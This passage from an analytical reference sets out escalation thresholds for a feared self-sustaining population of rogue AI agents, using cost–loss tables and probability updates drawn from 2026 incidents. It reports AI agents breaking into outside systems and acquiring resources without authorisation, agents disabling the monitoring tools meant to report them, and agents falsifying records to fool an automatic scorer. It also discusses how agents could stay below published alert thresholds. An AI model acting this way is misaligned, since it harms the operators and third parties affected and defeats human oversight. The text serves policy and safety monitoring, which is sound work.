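Self-replication or earning money alone would not settle whether to escalate. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that malware spread itself through more than 170 software packages in the first of two waves in May and June, but such a program can multiply without containing an AI model. An agent that earns money may also be running on a machine its operator can switch off.

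None of the incidents in the table clearly shows any of the three. Many of the later participants in the Hugging Face attack came from new batches of agents that OpenAI had started on 10 and 11 July. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell. The agents were recruiting from a supply that OpenAI controlled, so their growing numbers are not evidence of an R above 1. However, OpenAI did not detect the unusual activity on its own systems until 19 July. Agents can apparently go unnoticed for days, but that is easier than surviving a shutdown.

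There is less evidence on funding. IST reports that during one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model tried and failed to get money to pay for a phone number. Hindustan Times mentions an earlier research agent, ROME, that tried to mine cryptocurrency. Neither agent is known to have paid for its own computing power. The malicious software package that the Claude model published ran on 15 outside computers, but running it did not copy the model.

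This absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI through public information, describes loss of control as unlikely to show up in a single dramatic event. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) expects that agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden presence inside an AI company within six months. She helped investigate the attack, but her forecast is a personal judgement that goes well beyond what the investigators found.

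### A ladder with three levels

The ladder below is this reference's own illustration, and all its figures are assumptions. The threat is that unauthorised activity grows into a self-sustaining population of AI agents within a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). The ladder assumes a loss of $200 billion if nobody acts.

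| Level | Main actions | Cost | Loss prevented | Probability at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share information | Developers and governments exchange details in confidence | $1 million | $2 billion | 0.05% |
| Prepare | Staff response teams day and night, rehearse shutdowns, search for hidden agents | $200 million | $20 billion | 1.1% |
| Emergency action | Suspend the affected models, disconnect the data centres running them | $40 billion | $100 billion | 50% |

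The last column applies the cost–loss rule to each level, comparing it with the next cheaper option. Nobody can measure a probability of 1.1%, so officials would also need recognisable events as triggers. They would share information after one confirmed case of an agent acting without authority on an outside system. They would prepare if a second developer's agents did the same within 90 days, if incidents exceeded a tolerance, or if any of the three signs of a self-sustaining population appeared. They would take emergency action only if copies had survived their operator's attempt to shut them down and there was evidence that they were multiplying or obtaining their own computing power.

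Suppose the probability that the threat is real starts at 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, and a confirmed break-in is ten times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. The first break-in raises the probability to 0.2%, and a similar case at a second developer raises it to 2%. Raising it to 50% would then take evidence about 50 times as likely with the threat as without it.

Once several developers' agents have broken into outside systems during tests, further break-ins add little evidence that a self-sustaining population will follow, because more are likely either way. Multiplying by ten for each one would be a mistake. It would push the probability of such a population above 50% after four disclosures, by August, and would justify disconnecting data centres over incidents that had already ended.

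### When each level would have been reached

| Level | If everyone had learned of events at once | With public information |
|---|---|---|
| Share information | April | 16–21 July |
| Prepare | May | 30 July |
| Emergency action | Not reached | Not reached |

A strict duty to report would not have removed all of this delay, because the developers did not know either. Anthropic found its April case only when it went looking in July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything. OpenAI did have some warning, though, and conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*).

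The date when preparation starts does not depend much on how strong the second case was. If Anthropic's disclosure had only tripled the probability, to 0.6%, and the UK report on 4 August had tripled it again, preparation would have started five days later. The starting probability matters far more. At 1 in 500,000, the first two disclosures would have raised it only to 0.02%, too low even to justify sharing information. Someone who agrees with Cotra would start with a probability well above 1.1% and would have prepared before July.

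IST reached a broadly similar verdict on its own six-level scale. On 6 August it put the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases at Level 2, because they had affected real systems and all involved agents acquiring resources without authorisation. The two OpenAI agents that disabled monitoring in October were doing coding work, not security tests, so their cases arguably move the general level towards Level 3, which means a consistent pattern across different uses. IST's *Q&A* (2026) says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, and nothing in the public record suggests that they can't.

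The preparation level also needs a rule for ending. It could lapse after 90 days without another break-in, counting from the date of the latest break-in so that an old case disclosed late does not prolong it. Under this rule, the earliest it could lapse after the WorkOS breach is 28 January 2027. If new break-ins kept extending it, governments should fund the response teams permanently and reserve the alert for something worse.

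### Two likely false alarms

An AI agent's posts about rebellion are poor evidence of a plot, because a language model can write about rebelling without any plan to do so, and a person can write the same thing in the agent's name. Early in 2026, posts on Moltbook, a platform where AI agents write to one another, led to claims that agents were organising among themselves. Security researchers got into an exposed Moltbook database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which identify accounts to the platform. Anyone else who had found the tokens could probably have posted as somebody's agent.

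The posts alone would not have reached the lowest level of the ladder, because they did not show an agent acting on an outside system without authorization. Even if such posts were twice as likely with the threat as without it, they would raise the probability of the threat only from 0.02% to 0.04%. The exposed database was a real security flaw, so the alert that Gomez and colleagues recommended for it would have been justified even if every post had been a joke.

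The second case was in November 2026, when technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. The Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. He also said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyber attacks.

Taken literally, Mullin's figure implies a 2% chance of a cyber attack of any kind. If rogue agents accounted for a tenth of that, the chance that they were responsible would be 0.2%. That is high enough to ask developers in confidence whether any of their agents were active, but too low to prepare for an emergency. Investigators then traced the aviation failure to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed network capacity. A confidential enquiry would have taken little effort and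 ended without publicity, whereas speculating on television alarmed people without giving them anything to do.

### If rogue AI stays a nuisance

Many people expect rogue agents to remain an expensive nuisance, like ordinary malware. That would change L, the loss in the cost–loss rule. The table below adds a nuisance that costs $2 billion, keeping the costs of the three levels and the share of the loss that each prevents the same.

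| Level | Certain that it would be a catastrophe | 90% sure it would be a nuisance | Certain it would be a nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Prepare | 1.1% | 10% | Never worthwhile |
| Emergency action | 50% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

On the middle view, officials would have shared information from 30 July onward but not yet started to prepare. A government that had disconnected data centres in response to the Hugging Face attack would have overstated its severity, because the attack was real but soon over.

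Someone who is 90% sure that rogue AI would be only a nuisance could still change their mind. Copies that survived a shutdown and kept multiplying would be evidence both that the threat exists and that it is more than a nuisance. If they made the person certain of a catastrophe, the threshold for emergency action would fall back to 50%. People who disagree about the future can therefore agree in advance on which observations would change their response, though someone has to be looking for them.

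### Where the comparison with disease fails

Unlike a virus, an AI agent can read a published alert threshold and stay below it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators, but the same techniques could mislead both. In October, agents at OpenAI disabled the tools meant to report them, and OpenAI did not know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring.

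Monitors can partly counter concealment by AI agents by using evidence that the agents don't control. For example, Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and WorkOS noticed an unusual number of queries to its customer database. Governments can also publish the kinds of event that trigger escalation while keeping the exact tolerances and the timing of audits secret, though this makes the system harder for outsiders to check. Concealment affects pandemic warning systems too, as it did when Ebola cases were hidden in 2014. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes concealment into account by placing each incident in one of four tiers according to the oversight needed to catch or stop it. The top tier is for agents that resist an active investigation or shutdown, and a single case there should count for more than many in the lowest tier.

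Agents may also multiply too quickly to wait for a committee to meet. The unauthorised exchange of messages at OpenAI began with one agent on the evening of 8 July, and about 700 were attacking Hugging Face by the afternoon of 11 July, equivalent to doubling every seven hours. At that rate, a two-day wait for a meeting would allow a hundredfold increase, although the agents in July could recruit only from those that OpenAI had started. OpenAI concluded that safeguards must operate at the speed of the agents. Circuit breakers can contain agents inside one company, but disconnecting other people's data centres is too damaging to automate, so governments would have to decide beforehand who can order it within an hour and what evidence that person needs.

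The lack of history is harder to fix. Health agencies have decades of influenza records, whereas most of the known break-ins by AI agents date from a single year. A baseline also goes out of date when a developer releases a more persistent model. Developers could repeat a fixed set of tests on each new model and audit random samples of ordinary use, which would produce a usable rate within months. But that rate would only measure how often agents exceed their authority. Developers couldn't use it to estimate how often an escape leads to a self-sustaining population, because nobody has yet documented such a population.
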